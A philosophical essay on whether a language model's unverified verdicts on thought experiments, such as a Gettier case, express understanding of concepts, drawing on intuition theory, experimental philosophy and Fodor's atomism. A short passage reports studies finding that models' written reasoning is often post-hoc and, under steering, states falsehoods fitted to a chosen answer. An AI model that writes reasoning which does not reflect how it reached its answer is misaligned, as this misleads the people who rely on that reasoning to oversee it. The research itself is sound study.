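# Can a language model's unverified judgements express understanding of its concepts?

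## What is being asked when we ask whether a model has intuitions?

Philosophers often test an account of a concept by describing a case and asking whether the concept applies to it. In one such case, Bob's friend Jill drove a Buick for many years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. A thief recently stole the Buick, and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also an American car. Bob has not heard about the theft or the replacement. Does Bob know that Jill drives an American car, or does he only believe it?

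The standard verdict in philosophy is that Bob only believes the claim. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but the reason concerns a car that Jill no longer has, so the belief is true by luck. Such cases are named after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Bob meets that definition. Besides having a good reason, he believes the claim outright, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* requires, and the claim is true, which depends on how things are and not on what anyone can show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* entry, philosophers widely agree that the old definition is wrong or at least incomplete, but after dozens of papers they still haven't agreed on a replacement.

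So people who say that Bob does not know can hardly be getting the answer from an accepted definition. They hear the story and the answer comes to them. Many philosophers think such an answer expresses an understanding of the concept of knowledge that the person already has. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also be given Bob's story and print "Bob does not know". Could the model's answer express understanding too, and what would have to be true of the model for that?

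### The terms of the question

A verdict is an answer to whether a concept applies to a described case. A judgement is the state of taking something to be true, and a printed verdict is at best evidence of a judgement. A judgement is unverified if the judge reaches it without proof, calculation, observation or look-up. Phoning Jill to ask about her car counts as observation, and recalling from a lecture what one is supposed to say about Bob is in effect looking the answer up.

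Here, an intuition is an unverified judgement explained by the judge's understanding of its concepts. Philosophers have several rival definitions, and this one is stricter than some. Stich and Tobia's *Intuition and Its Critics* applies the word to any judgement about a philosophical thought experiment that comes to mind almost at once, without the person being aware of any conscious reasoning. The stricter definition adds a claim about where the judgement comes from. Stich and Tobia quote a version of this claim from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that possessing a concept tends to produce intuitions that accord with its content. If Goldman is right, the verdict on Bob is evidence about a person's concept of knowledge, much as a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical is evidence about the grammar in her head.

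Concepts are components of thoughts, as words are components of sentences. The thought that Bob knows what Jill drives, for example, contains the concept of knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, treat them as mental representations smaller than a whole thought. Others think a concept is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about cats. Still others think it is an abstract object that many minds can grasp. The choice affects what would count as evidence about a model. It makes sense to look for a concept inside the model if concepts are representations, but if they are abilities, the main evidence is what the model can do.

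The reference of a concept is whatever in the world it picks out. Its content is what makes it a concept of one thing rather than another, and this may include more than its reference. For example, "gold" and "element with atomic number 79" pick out the same stuff, as Laurence and Margolis point out, but they present it in different ways, and a jeweller could have the first concept without the second.

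To possess a concept is to have it well enough to think with it. Possessing a concept brings conceptual competence, the ability to apply it correctly. Laurence and Margolis distinguish two senses of "apply". In the first, the concept of knowledge either applies to Bob or doesn't, whatever anyone says about him. In the second, a reader applies the concept to Bob or declines to, and can be mistaken. Competence enables the reader to apply the concept when it does in fact apply and to decline when it doesn't, but the reader won't always get this right, because even a competent judge may be tired or misread the story.

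There is also a gap between words and concepts. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) observe in *Experimental Philosophy* that participants in studies of case judgements are usually asked whether a term fits, and that drawing a conclusion about the concept takes a further inference. This gap is easy to overlook with people, but much of the dispute about models is over whether a model, having learned from text, might use the word "know" well without having the concept.

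Theories of concepts disagree about what gives a concept its content. Conceptual atomism holds that a concept's link to what it refers to fixes its content, whatever else the thinker believes or infers. Theory-theory holds that a concept's place in an explanatory theory of its domain makes it the concept it is. Conceptual-role accounts hold that a concept's role in inference and thought fixes its content.

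A verdict is grounded in content if the concept's content explains the verdict. In most writing on language models, "grounding" means something else. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a philosophical paper from 2026, lists referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic grounding among the notions in use. The oldest worry comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In his comparison, which appears in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Harnad thought that symbols must eventually connect to something outside language, such as perception. A connection to the senses is called sensory grounding. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that sensory grounding is not enough for a representation to be about anything in the world, because it only connects one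 representation to another within the same system.

A system can have sensory grounding without its verdicts being grounded in content. For example, a robot with a camera could watch Jill park her Pontiac and still answer the question about Bob by picking an option at random. Whether a system that has only ever processed text could give a verdict grounded in content depends on whether it can have contentful concepts. Someone who thinks that all content starts in the senses will say that it cannot.

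### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) gives the example "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. To produce longer text, the model adds a token to the sequence and repeats the computation.

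Training has two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text and code. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given Bob's story, it may continue with a second story or a paragraph in the style of an epistemology textbook. Post-training then adapts the base model to conversation, first with examples of questions and suitable replies, then with human rankings of its outputs, which push it towards replies that people find helpful, honest and harmless. The post-trained model will normally answer the question about Bob. The people who wrote the examples and ranked the outputs may have influenced that answer, for instance by preferring cautious ones, which is a reason to look at base models too.

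### Three ways of eliciting the verdict

One way is to ask the model nothing and read its probabilities. The experimenter supplies Bob's story and compares two continuations:

log P("Bob knows that Jill drives an American car") − log P("Bob does not know that Jill drives an American car").

A positive difference means that the model gives the sentence with "knows" the higher probability. The experimenter has to score complete sentences, because the model might give the words "does not know" a high probability on their own just because Bob does not know about the theft, which is a separate question from whether he knows the nationality of Jill's car. The longer sentence also tends to score lower because of its length, since the log probability of a phrase is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, none of which is above zero. A sensible remedy is to compute the same difference for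 a story in which Jill still has the Buick and compare the two results.

The second way is to ask the model whether Bob knows or only believes it, and to require an immediate answer. The experimenter can record the word the model prints, or again compare probabilities, this time those of the two possible answers. This method differs from the first in the text the model has to continue, which is now a question about the story.

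Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, showed that measuring a model's probabilities and asking it a question can give different results. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, one can compare the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words to it and ask which word is most likely to come next. Across six models, comparing probabilities generally worked as well as asking or better, and the results differed more as the question became less like plain word prediction. A model that is asked must also understand the question and report an answer, and these extra demands can hide what smaller models are able to do (*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, 2024).

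Larger models complicate that advice. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran both methods on 21 open models, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Every model did better than chance on both methods. Models below 70 billion parameters did better on direct probabilities, while models of that size or larger did better when asked. Yet the two sets of answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These were judgements of grammar, so the result applies to verdicts about knowledge only by analogy. Still, anyone who reports "the model's verdict" on Bob should say which method produced it. Researchers often have to ask the model, because the probabilities they need are not available for most commercial models.

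A difference in probability may not be a judgement, since it may only measure which sentence is likelier to appear in a given kind of text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible, though unproven, that models have credences, or degrees of confidence in a claim. They also think it quite possible that researchers' techniques for measuring credences fail to track them. The same doubt applies to the direct method. An immediate answer is a somewhat better candidate for a judgement because it at least responds to the question.

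Both methods can yield an unverified judgement, if they yield a judgement at all, because the model writes out no argument and consults no source. The model performs a lot of computation before its first word, but hidden processing does not disqualify human intuitions either. According to Stich and Tobia, linguists in Chomsky's tradition assume that a speaker's language system uses rules she cannot consciously inspect to infer whether a sentence is grammatical, and they still call the result an intuition. Memory is a more serious problem, because Bob's story has been in print for a quarter of a century and a current model's training text quite probably contains it along with the standard verdict. The presence of test items or close relatives of them in the training text is called contamination. A model that reproduces a stored verdict is like the student who remembers the lecture, so a fair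 test needs cases that are new to the model.

The third way is to let the model reason in writing before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. It is doubtful whether the resulting verdict is unverified. The model may write that Bob's belief is true, that he has good evidence, that the evidence has nothing to do with the Pontiac, and that knowledge excludes this kind of luck. If those steps produced the verdict, the model derived it from a principle, and the verdict doesn't show what the model would judge without one.

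But the steps may not have produced the verdict. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict five small models' final answers from their internal states at the last token before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.99 in every model on whether some social behaviour was acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Of the tasks they tried, social acceptability looks most like the question about Bob, and written reasoning hardly changed accuracy on that task. Pushing the internal states towards the opposite answer often changed the answer, and sometimes the written reasoning then included a falsehood that fitted the new answer. For example, one model stated that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

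These models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The same push rarely changed the answer in a reasoning model that the team also tested. But other work has found early choices in reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal state whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. By altering that state, they reversed the choice in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test.

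However, a readable answer is weaker evidence of a settled choice than it seems, because a probe can pick up the words a model is about to produce instead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a model during its reasoning, just before it named a candidate answer that it would later reject. The probe identified that candidate 97 per cent of the time and the final answer 22 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate. These findings do not conflict with those of Cox and colleagues, who probed before the reasoning began.

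A verdict that follows written reasoning may therefore be the conclusion of an argument or an immediate verdict with an argument added, and we can't tell which from the text alone. The immediate answer is the best of the three for testing intuitions, with direct probabilities as a check where they are available.

### Three questions in one

Suppose a model immediately gives the standard verdict on Bob in a version of the story that is new to it. Whether this is an intuition depends first on whether the model has the concept of knowledge. We cannot conclude that it lacks the concept just because it only learned to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. The three accounts of content set different conditions for having a concept, and a model could meet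 one account's condition and fail another's.

A model's verdict expresses understanding of a concept only if the model has the concept and the concept explains the verdict. People have the concepts they use in moral judgements, yet Stich and Tobia review experiments in which such judgements shifted with the order of the cases, or with a dirty pizza box nearby. A pizza box does not change anyone's concept of what is permissible, so something else must explain that shift. A model could likewise have the concept of knowledge and still answer "does not know" because the story resembles others that ended with those words. An error need not show that the model lacks the concept, since a competent judge can make mistakes.

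Correct verdicts alone cannot settle whether a model understands a concept. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table, and its answers could match those of a person who understands. Real models produce text that is absent from their training data, so they are not such tables, but their correct answers can still come from shallow cues. Testing them on new cases helps rule this out. Researchers can also intervene inside a model. When they erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, its verb agreement got worse, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information. To run a similar test for the concept of knowledge, researchers would first have to say what to erase.

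## What must explain a judgement for it to express understanding?

Two people can give the same verdict on Bob for different reasons, and perhaps only one of them is drawing on an understanding of knowledge. To tell them apart, we need to know which feature of a judgement makes it an intuition. In *Intuitions and Relativity* (2010), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig distinguishes five candidates: how the judgement feels, what it is about, what justification it has, what role it plays in an inquiry, and where it comes from. He thinks the origin is basic, and that an intuition is a judgement that comes solely from the judge's competence in the concepts it contains.

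### Why the origin comes first

Definitions that rely on the other four features are too broad or incomplete. The verdict on Bob seems obvious to many philosophers, but so does the claim that Paris is the capital of France, which they learned at school. Cohnitz and Häggqvist (2009), in *The Role of Intuitions in Philosophy*, mention several philosophers who think intuitions always concern what is possible or necessary. However, someone can accept a necessary truth, such as a theorem, because a mathematician vouches for it. Defining an intuition as a judgement with a special kind of justification leaves open what justifies it. And if an intuition is whatever philosophers test their theories against, a prejudice could count as one.

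But if competence produces the verdict, that would explain its other features. People apply familiar concepts without conscious inference, so the answer comes at once. The verdict concerns what knowledge requires, so it should hold for any case like Bob's, real or invented. Someone who has the concept is in a good position to say whether it applies to a well-described case, so her verdict is a fair test of a definition.

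The word "solely" allows for the attention and memory a reader needs to follow Bob's story, because they don't give her grounds for her verdict. The story states the facts that matter, including that a Pontiac is an American car, so she doesn't have to supply them. Her verdict is best read as the conditional claim that if things are as described, Bob does not know. A reader who wrongly imagines that Bob has seen the new car is judging a different case.

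One drawback of defining intuitions by their origin is that origins are hard to detect. Cohnitz and Häggqvist point out that introspection can't reveal how an intuition arises, apart from some negative facts, such as that the person isn't remembering the answer or consciously inferring it. So a philosopher who finds the verdict on Bob obvious may need psychology to find out whether it is an intuition in Ludwig's sense. We can't settle where a verdict came from just by asking the judge, whether the judge is a person or a language model.

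### Does an intuition have to seem true?

Some philosophers think that an account based on origin leaves out the main thing. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, holds that to have an intuition is for something to seem true, and that this seeming is a conscious episode that is intellectual rather than sensory. For example, "it is not both raining and cold" is equivalent to "either it is not raining or it is not cold" by one of De Morgan's laws. When people first consider such a law, it may seem neither true nor false. After a moment's reflection it suddenly seems true, and Bealer takes that change to be the arrival of an intuition.

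Bealer also separates seeming from believing. He believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, although they don't seem true to him. It also still seems to him that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says, although the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false") led him to stop believing this general principle. He compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line still looks longer than another after you have measured both and found them equal. In his book *Intuition* (2013), Elijah Chudnoff adds that thinkers who have an intuition must also seem to themselves to be aware of what makes the claim true, as when someone thinks about a circle and seems to see why any two of its diameters must cross.

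If Bealer or Chudnoff is right, a model that lacks conscious experience has no intuitions, however well it applies its concepts. Ludwig rejects this requirement, doubting that there is a state of seeming separate from judging, or being inclined to judge, that something is so. Bealer's example of the Liar doesn't clearly show otherwise, since Bealer might be inclined to accept the principle but hold back because he knows about the paradox. Cohnitz and Häggqvist describe a similar view, due to Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux, that intuitions are inclinations to believe.

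Ludwig's emphasis on origin also gives us a reason not to rely on the feeling, even if it exists. Years of seminars could make "Bob does not know" seem true to a philosopher who would once have said the opposite, and that feeling might come from the seminars and not from her concept. So the feeling is not enough for a judgement to express understanding. I doubt that it is necessary either. If someone applied a concept correctly and for the right reasons but reported no such feeling, it would be odd to conclude that her judgements did not express her understanding. Readers who reserve the word "intuition" for conscious beings can still ask whether a model's judgements come from competence.

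### Bealer's account of understanding

Ludwig's definition needs an account of competence. Bealer offers one, but he reverses Ludwig's order of explanation by accounting for understanding in terms of the intuitions a person could have.

Bealer first sets aside a weak sense of having a concept. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects joints, so the man misunderstands the concept, yet he has beliefs about arthritis and his doctor can correct them. Bealer says such a person possesses the concept nominally. He allows that someone might also possess a concept nominally just because other people would attribute the relevant beliefs to them, as they do with animals and children. Someone understands a concept, or possesses it determinately, when they have it without such errors or gaps and without relying on other people's attributions.

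Suppose that a pupil has mastered the concept of a polygon, except that she may be unclear about triangles and rectangles, and that the correct definition of a polygon is either "a closed plane figure" or "a closed plane figure with at least five sides". (Bealer assumes that the sides are straight.) Bealer's first proposal is that she understands the concept if and only if she would have the intuition that a triangle or a rectangle can be a polygon if that is true, and would lack it if that is false. More generally, the intuitions of someone who understands a concept will track the truth about what falls under it.

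The word "would" causes trouble, because the pupil's intuitions depend on which questions she considers and on how intelligent and attentive she is. So Bealer asks what it is possible for her to work out. Imagine that she collects intuitions about examples, looks for the theory that best fits them, tests it on further examples and starts again. As she goes on, she becomes more intelligent and learns new concepts. She settles a claim p stably if she reaches a point at which her best theory affirms p and would go on affirming it however much she improved. In symbols, slightly simplified:

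∃l ∃c [A(l, c, p) ∧ □ ∀l′ > l ∀c′ > c A(l′, c′, p)]

Here l is a level of cognitive ability, c is a stock of concepts, and A(l, c, p) means that her best theory affirms p when she has both. The box means "necessarily". She must understand p in the same way throughout, or she would be answering a different question.

Bealer then defines understanding by three properties. The first is correctness, meaning that whatever a thinker could stably settle while understanding it in this way is true. He also requires a weak form of completeness. For every truth about what her concept picks out, the thinker could settle that some counterpart of it holds. If her concept is of water, the counterpart may concern a liquid other than water, in a world that seems the same to its inhabitants. Bealer cannot require that she could settle every such truth itself, because no amount of reflection will reveal that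 water is H₂O. Reflection can reveal roughly what kind of thing water is, for instance that if all our water is H₂O, then a liquid on another planet that looks and tastes the same but has a different composition is not water.

This weaker requirement counts too many people as understanding a concept. Hilary Putnam could not tell beeches from elms, although he knew that both were trees. Bealer therefore adds that someone who understands a concept must be able to take in, without changing how she understands it, any relevant truth that she can believe. Putnam would fail this added requirement, because after learning enough about elms he would understand a concept that he had only partly understood before.

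Bealer's definition looks circular because it explains understanding by the answers a thinker could reach to questions that she understands. He replies that the definition doesn't assume we already know which way of understanding is the full one. It starts from all the ways people can understand a claim, including partial and mistaken ones, and picks out the one that has the three properties. As Bealer explains in *Concept Possession* (1998), philosophers use the same method to define mental states by their roles. They might define pain, for example, as the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to make people pull away, which doesn't use the word "pain" in the description.

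I think the reply works, but only because Bealer treats intuition as a kind of seeming that we can recognise without first knowing what the thinker understands. Ludwig defines an intuition as a product of competence, so Bealer's definition of understanding would be circular if it used Ludwig's definition of intuition. It would also be circular if it used the definition of intuition given here, which relies on the notion of understanding too. To apply that definition, we first need an account of understanding, which has to come from a theory of what gives concepts their content.

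Some critics object that Bealer demands too much, since a person can understand a concept without having intuitions about how it relates to every other concept. Bealer replies that they have misread his requirement, which covers only claims that the person already understands as a whole. She need only be able to settle those claims, perhaps after becoming more intelligent. If she would have no relevant intuitions at any level of intelligence, Bealer would conclude that she did not fully understand the concepts.

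For a language model, the pattern of judgements over many questions therefore matters, including what would happen to the errors if the model became more capable. That effect on the errors is difficult to test. We can imagine a pupil becoming cleverer while her concept of a polygon stays the same, but a model usually becomes more capable through further training, which may also change what it understands.

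### What an intuition is evidence about

Hilary Kornblith does not share Goldman's view that a verdict on a case is evidence about the thinker's own concept. He holds that philosophers should study knowledge itself, as a natural phenomenon, much as chemists study gold. Goldman replies in *Philosophical intuitions* that philosophers give imaginary examples the same weight as real ones. This would be strange if they were studying a natural phenomenon, since a chemist learns nothing new about gold from an imaginary sample. It makes sense if they are studying the concept, because a person can apply her concept of knowledge to an imaginary Bob as well as to a real one.

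Fedyk (2009), in *Philosophical Intuitions*, distinguishes between using a verdict as evidence about how the thinker represents knowledge and using it as evidence about whether someone in Bob's position has knowledge. Fedyk suggests that reliabilists, who think that knowledge depends on whether a reliable process produced the belief, may represent knowledge differently from most people. A reliabilist's verdict could then accurately express her own concept but be poor evidence of what most people mean, or even of what knowledge is.

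A model might likewise have a concept that differs a little from ours. If it answered "Bob knows" in every version of the story, it might be misapplying our concept or correctly applying another one. In *Intuitions, Conceptual Engineering, and Conceptual Fixed Points*, Eklund suggests approaching this question by comparing two communities. If a community used "water" much as we do but steadily insisted that the look-alike liquid on the other planet is water, we would probably decide that its members mean something slightly different by the word. We would be more likely to say that a community disagrees with us about what is wrong if it steadily denied that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people.

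Eklund uses the term "competence intuitions" for verdicts of the first kind. They are reliable because people's tendency to give them is part of what makes their words mean what they do. He finds Gettier verdicts hard to classify because saying that someone knows something also expresses approval of their position with respect to it, which makes "knows" somewhat like "wrong". He also accepts, following Timothy Williamson, that someone may lack a given intuition and still have the concept. So a model that consistently gave an unusual verdict on Bob might have a different concept of knowledge or be mistaken about knowledge. To decide which, we would have to look at how it used "know" elsewhere.

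### When survey answers disagree

The same puzzle arises with people. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave the story of Bob and Jill to participants from different cultural backgrounds and asked whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes". Of the 66 Western participants, 74 per cent chose "only believes", compared with 43 per cent of the 23 East Asian participants and 39 per cent of the 23 participants from the Indian subcontinent. In another story, Pat sees a zebra at the zoo but would not have noticed if it had been a cleverly disguised mule. Here 69 per cent of 62 Western participants and half of 24 participants from the Indian subcontinent chose "only believes".

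They concluded that if intuitions about knowledge vary in this way, a large part of traditional work on knowledge is in serious trouble, though they admitted that the question was still open. One could also conclude that the groups have different concepts of knowledge. Both conclusions depend on the answers being intuitions.

Ludwig disputes this in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*. He describes surveys of this kind as using thought experiments for anthropology, to investigate when a group of people apply their concepts. He replies that a participant's answer need not be an intuition. She may assume that Bob has heard about the theft, or that someone who has driven a Buick for years would surely buy another American car. She may also take "really knows" to be about how sure Bob feels. Her answer is then little evidence about her concept of knowledge, even if it is the standard answer.

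I think Ludwig is right, but his reply can be abused. If philosophers may dismiss every unwelcome answer as something other than an intuition, no survey could count against them. To dismiss an answer fairly, they would need independent evidence that the participant had misread the case, such as a wrong answer to a question about what Bob had heard. They would also have to apply the same standard to their own verdicts. Edouard Machery and three colleagues, whom Cohnitz and Häggqvist quote, suspect that the long training and selection of philosophy students reinforce the intuitions their teachers approve of.

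Larger studies have since cast doubt on the cultural difference. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three stories. Each participant judged both Gettier cases and ordinary cases of justified true belief. They were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases, so the standard verdict that the person in a Gettier case lacks knowledge has some support well outside Western philosophy departments. An earlier survey at 24 sites, in 17 languages, also found this verdict in very different places. According to the philosopher Jonathan Stoltz, Indo-Tibetan thinkers discussed similar cases as early as the eighth century and agreed that the person lacks knowledge.

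But the size of the effect in the 2024 study depended on the story, and was smallest in a case where the person's belief concerns a genuine object that could easily have been a fake. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may be responding partly to things unrelated to knowledge, such as what the character is like. A failure to replicate a cultural difference is also not always strong evidence against it. One critic of an overview of replications in Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* noted that it included very few studies of demographic differences, and that such differences tend to be small and so easy to miss.

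Even a careful reader of the story may have more than one intuition about it. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that this often happens with long-standing philosophical questions. In his main example, a town bans anyone who lives within 50 feet of someone else from making music at home after midnight. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. Her singing violates the rule's wording but doesn't defeat its purpose, and Knobe himself felt inclined to say both that she broke the rule and that she didn't. In one study, most participants sometimes followed the wording of rules and sometimes their purpose. In another, participants could win money by giving the same answer as someone else, and this made them more likely to follow the wording.

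Those participants' answers depended partly on what they expected another person to say. Knobe limits his claim to questions that have long divided philosophers, so it may not apply to Bob's case, on which most philosophers agree. But his examples show that a person may have an intuition and then choose an answer for some further reason. A post-trained model could likewise choose an answer for reasons that have little to do with its concept of knowledge.

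### One verdict with four histories

Suppose that four students read the story of Bob and Jill, and each says at once that Bob does not know.

Maya read the same story in a textbook last year and remembers the answer. Tom has never seen the story, but a lecturer he trusts told him this morning that characters like Bob lack knowledge. Ruth has read dozens of philosophers' stories and noticed that when one includes a thief or a secret swap, the character usually turns out not to know. Sam has only used "know" in ordinary life. He sees that Bob's belief is true by luck and judges that it isn't knowledge, though he might struggle to explain why.

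Only Sam's verdict clearly expresses his understanding of knowledge. The others may understand the concept just as well, and would need some grasp of it to follow the story, but their understanding doesn't explain why they said "does not know" rather than "knows". Maya would have given the opposite answer if the textbook had printed it. The same is true of Tom and his lecturer, and of Ruth and her stories.

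Changing the story helps to tell Maya, Ruth and Sam apart. Suppose that the thief takes Jill's bicycle and she buys another, while the Buick stays in her garage. Bob's reason for thinking that she drives an American car still holds, so he knows it. Maya may miss the change and repeat the answer she remembers. Ruth may go wrong because the story still contains a thief and a replacement. Sam should change his verdict. But if Ruth has seen enough stories, including some with irrelevant thefts, her rule may give the right answer here too, and we would need stranger cases to tell her apart from Sam.

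Another test is to tell the students that most people in a distant town say "Bob knows". If Ruth was generalising about what people say, this is direct evidence against her generalisation. Sam is more likely to think that the townspeople have misread the story or use the word differently. But someone who defers to others about the meaning of a word will also change his answer, as Burge's patient does when the doctor corrects him, so changing an answer doesn't prove that it was a generalisation.

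### On which side does training text fall?

Sam also learned from experience. If he hadn't heard people say "know" thousands of times, he would not have the word and might not have the concept. But experience can either enable someone to have a concept or supply evidence for a judgement in which the concept occurs. You may need to see colours to have the concepts of red and green. Once you have them, you can judge that nothing is red and green all over at the same time without inspecting any more surfaces, but you still need to look, or ask someone, to judge that the neighbour's door is red.

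A judgement can come from competence if experience only enabled the thinker to acquire its concepts, but not if experience supplied the grounds for the judgement. Hearing "know" only enabled Sam to acquire the concept, while Maya's textbook is her evidence for her judgement.

Some of a model's training text could enable a concept rather than serve as evidence, even though the model learned by predicting which words follow which. People also learn concepts from text and talk. Many first meet the concept of a contract in print, and they can then judge new cases that the text never mentioned. Novels in which characters know things, guess them or are right by accident could enable a model's concept of knowledge in the same way. Other training text contains Bob's story with the standard verdict attached, or a general claim that luck rules out knowledge. If the model's answer depends on those passages,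 they serve as evidence, like Maya's textbook or Tom's lecturer.

Bealer imagines a similar case, in which someone acquires beliefs by rote from texts he trusts, without those beliefs ever affecting his intuitions. He could state many truths about a subject while the gaps and mistakes in his understanding remained. A model could have the same problem with the concept of knowledge. It might report what philosophers say about Gettier cases and even explain why, yet wrongly judge that a character in a detective story knows something when he is only right by luck.

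Teaching the use of a word is not always sharply distinct from giving evidence about how people apply it. A sentence in a novel such as "She had guessed right, but she hadn't known" helps to teach the use of "know", and also gives a little evidence that people withhold the word from lucky guessers. A model trained on thousands of such sentences may have acquired the concept of knowledge, or only a statistical rule about where the word appears. Children also learn words from examples, so the fact that a model generalised during training doesn't show that it lacks the concept. We need to know what the training left in the model, and whether that is enough to count as a concept depends on what gives concepts their content.

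In principle, we could remove every Gettier case and every discussion of luck and knowledge from a model's training text, keep the ordinary uses of "know", and see whether a model trained on the rest still gives the standard verdict. If it does, the removed text was not needed as evidence. If it does not, the verdict may have rested on that text, although the text might also have helped the model to acquire the concept.

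### Conditions for a judgement that expresses understanding

A model's verdict on a case expresses its understanding of a concept if the verdict meets the following conditions. They don't require a conscious seeming, though a follower of Bealer would require one before calling the verdict an intuition.

1. The model judges that the concept applies or does not apply. It doesn't merely find one sentence more probable than another.
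2. The model has the concept, according to whichever account of content we are using, and we have checked whether its concept is the same as ours.
3. The judgement is unverified. The model has not worked the answer out in writing or looked it up, and it is not repeating a verdict stored from its training text.
4. The content of the concept explains the verdict. The verdict changes when we change a fact that matters to whether the concept applies, stays the same when we change only names and scenery, and does not depend on which answer people would approve of.
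5. The training text enabled the model to have the concept. It did not supply the evidence for this particular verdict, either as testimony or as a generalisation about what people say.

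## If a concept's content is only its link to the world, can judgements reveal it?

On the simplest account of content, a concept is about horses because horses cause it to occur in people's minds, much as smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes smoke. The thinker's beliefs about horses play no part. On this account, Sam's concept is a concept of knowledge because something in his head is linked to knowledge itself. It is then unclear why his verdict on Bob should be evidence about that link.

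### Fodor's informational atomism

The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the best-known version, informational atomism. He starts from the idea that concepts are symbols in the head and that thinking is computation over them. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that a symbol gets its content from its lawful relation to a property in the world, and the second is that most concepts we express with a single word have no parts. For example, the concept HORSE (concepts are usually written in capitals) does not contain ANIMAL or FOUR-LEGGED.

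A lawful relation covers what would happen as well as what does happen. Horses would cause the symbol in many situations that never arise. The property doesn't need any instances now, which is how people can have a concept of the dodo.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses an example that goes back to Dennis Stampe to explain why content would depend on causation rather than resemblance. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and someone has a photograph of Judy. It looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera.

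### How a thought can be wrong

Suppose horses cause a symbol, S, in Anna's mind. One dark night she sees a cow across a field, the cow causes S, and she wrongly thinks there is a horse there. But if S meant whatever causes it, it would mean "horse, or cow on a dark night", and she would be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. To solve it, a causal theory must separate the causes that fix the content of S from the rest without using the notion of meaning, which the theory is supposed to explain.

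Fred Dretske proposed that the meaning of S depends only on what caused Anna to use it while she was learning it. Fodor replied that a cow in poor light would also have caused S if she had seen one on the last day of her lessons, so the lessons might equally have taught her "horse or cow". Appealing to the fact that her teacher meant horses would rely on meaning, which the proposal is supposed to explain.

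Fodor's own solution compares what depends on what. Cows cause S in Anna only because she mistakes them for horses, and she couldn't do that unless horses caused S. Horses, however, would go on causing S even if she never mistook a cow for one again. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. Following the Encyclopedia's statement of the theory, S means horse if:

1. it is a law that horses cause S;
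2. whenever things of another kind cause S, their doing so depends on horses causing S, but horses causing S does not depend on them;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, whichever link came first.

Let H be "horses cause S" and C be "cows cause S", and read A □→ B as "if A were the case, B would be the case". For Anna's cow, the second condition then amounts to:

¬H □→ ¬C, and ¬C □→ H.

S therefore means horse, and Anna's thought about the cow is false. The third condition rules out a different kind of counterexample. In Pavlov's experiments, dogs came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, yet salivating is not a thought about food. If a trained dog stopped salivating at food, it might still salivate at the bell for a while, so the bell's effect does not depend on food's effect in the way Fodor requires.

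This solution has well-known problems. An electrode in Anna's brain could presumably trigger S whether or not horses did, so the second condition may never hold in a real brain. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that the dependence must hold between the laws governing actual thinkers, so it is not enough to describe a hypothetical thinker who meets the conditions. Philosophers still don't agree on how to pick out the causes that fix content. Gifford (2016) defends atomism in *Structuring Thought* but admits that it is "under constant fire". An atomist could drop asymmetric dependence and look for another kind of causal link, so what follows relies mainly on the more general idea that a link to the world fixes content.

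### Why having the concept guarantees no verdict

On this view, having the concept HORSE means having a symbol with the right link to horses, however the link is maintained. Most people recognise horses by sight, a blind person may do so by touch and sound, and a forensic scientist might detect one from a hair. Someone could lack the belief that horses are animals and still have a symbol linked to horses in a way that doesn't depend on that belief. So the belief is not necessary for having the concept, and the same reasoning applies to every other belief, inference and verdict about horses.

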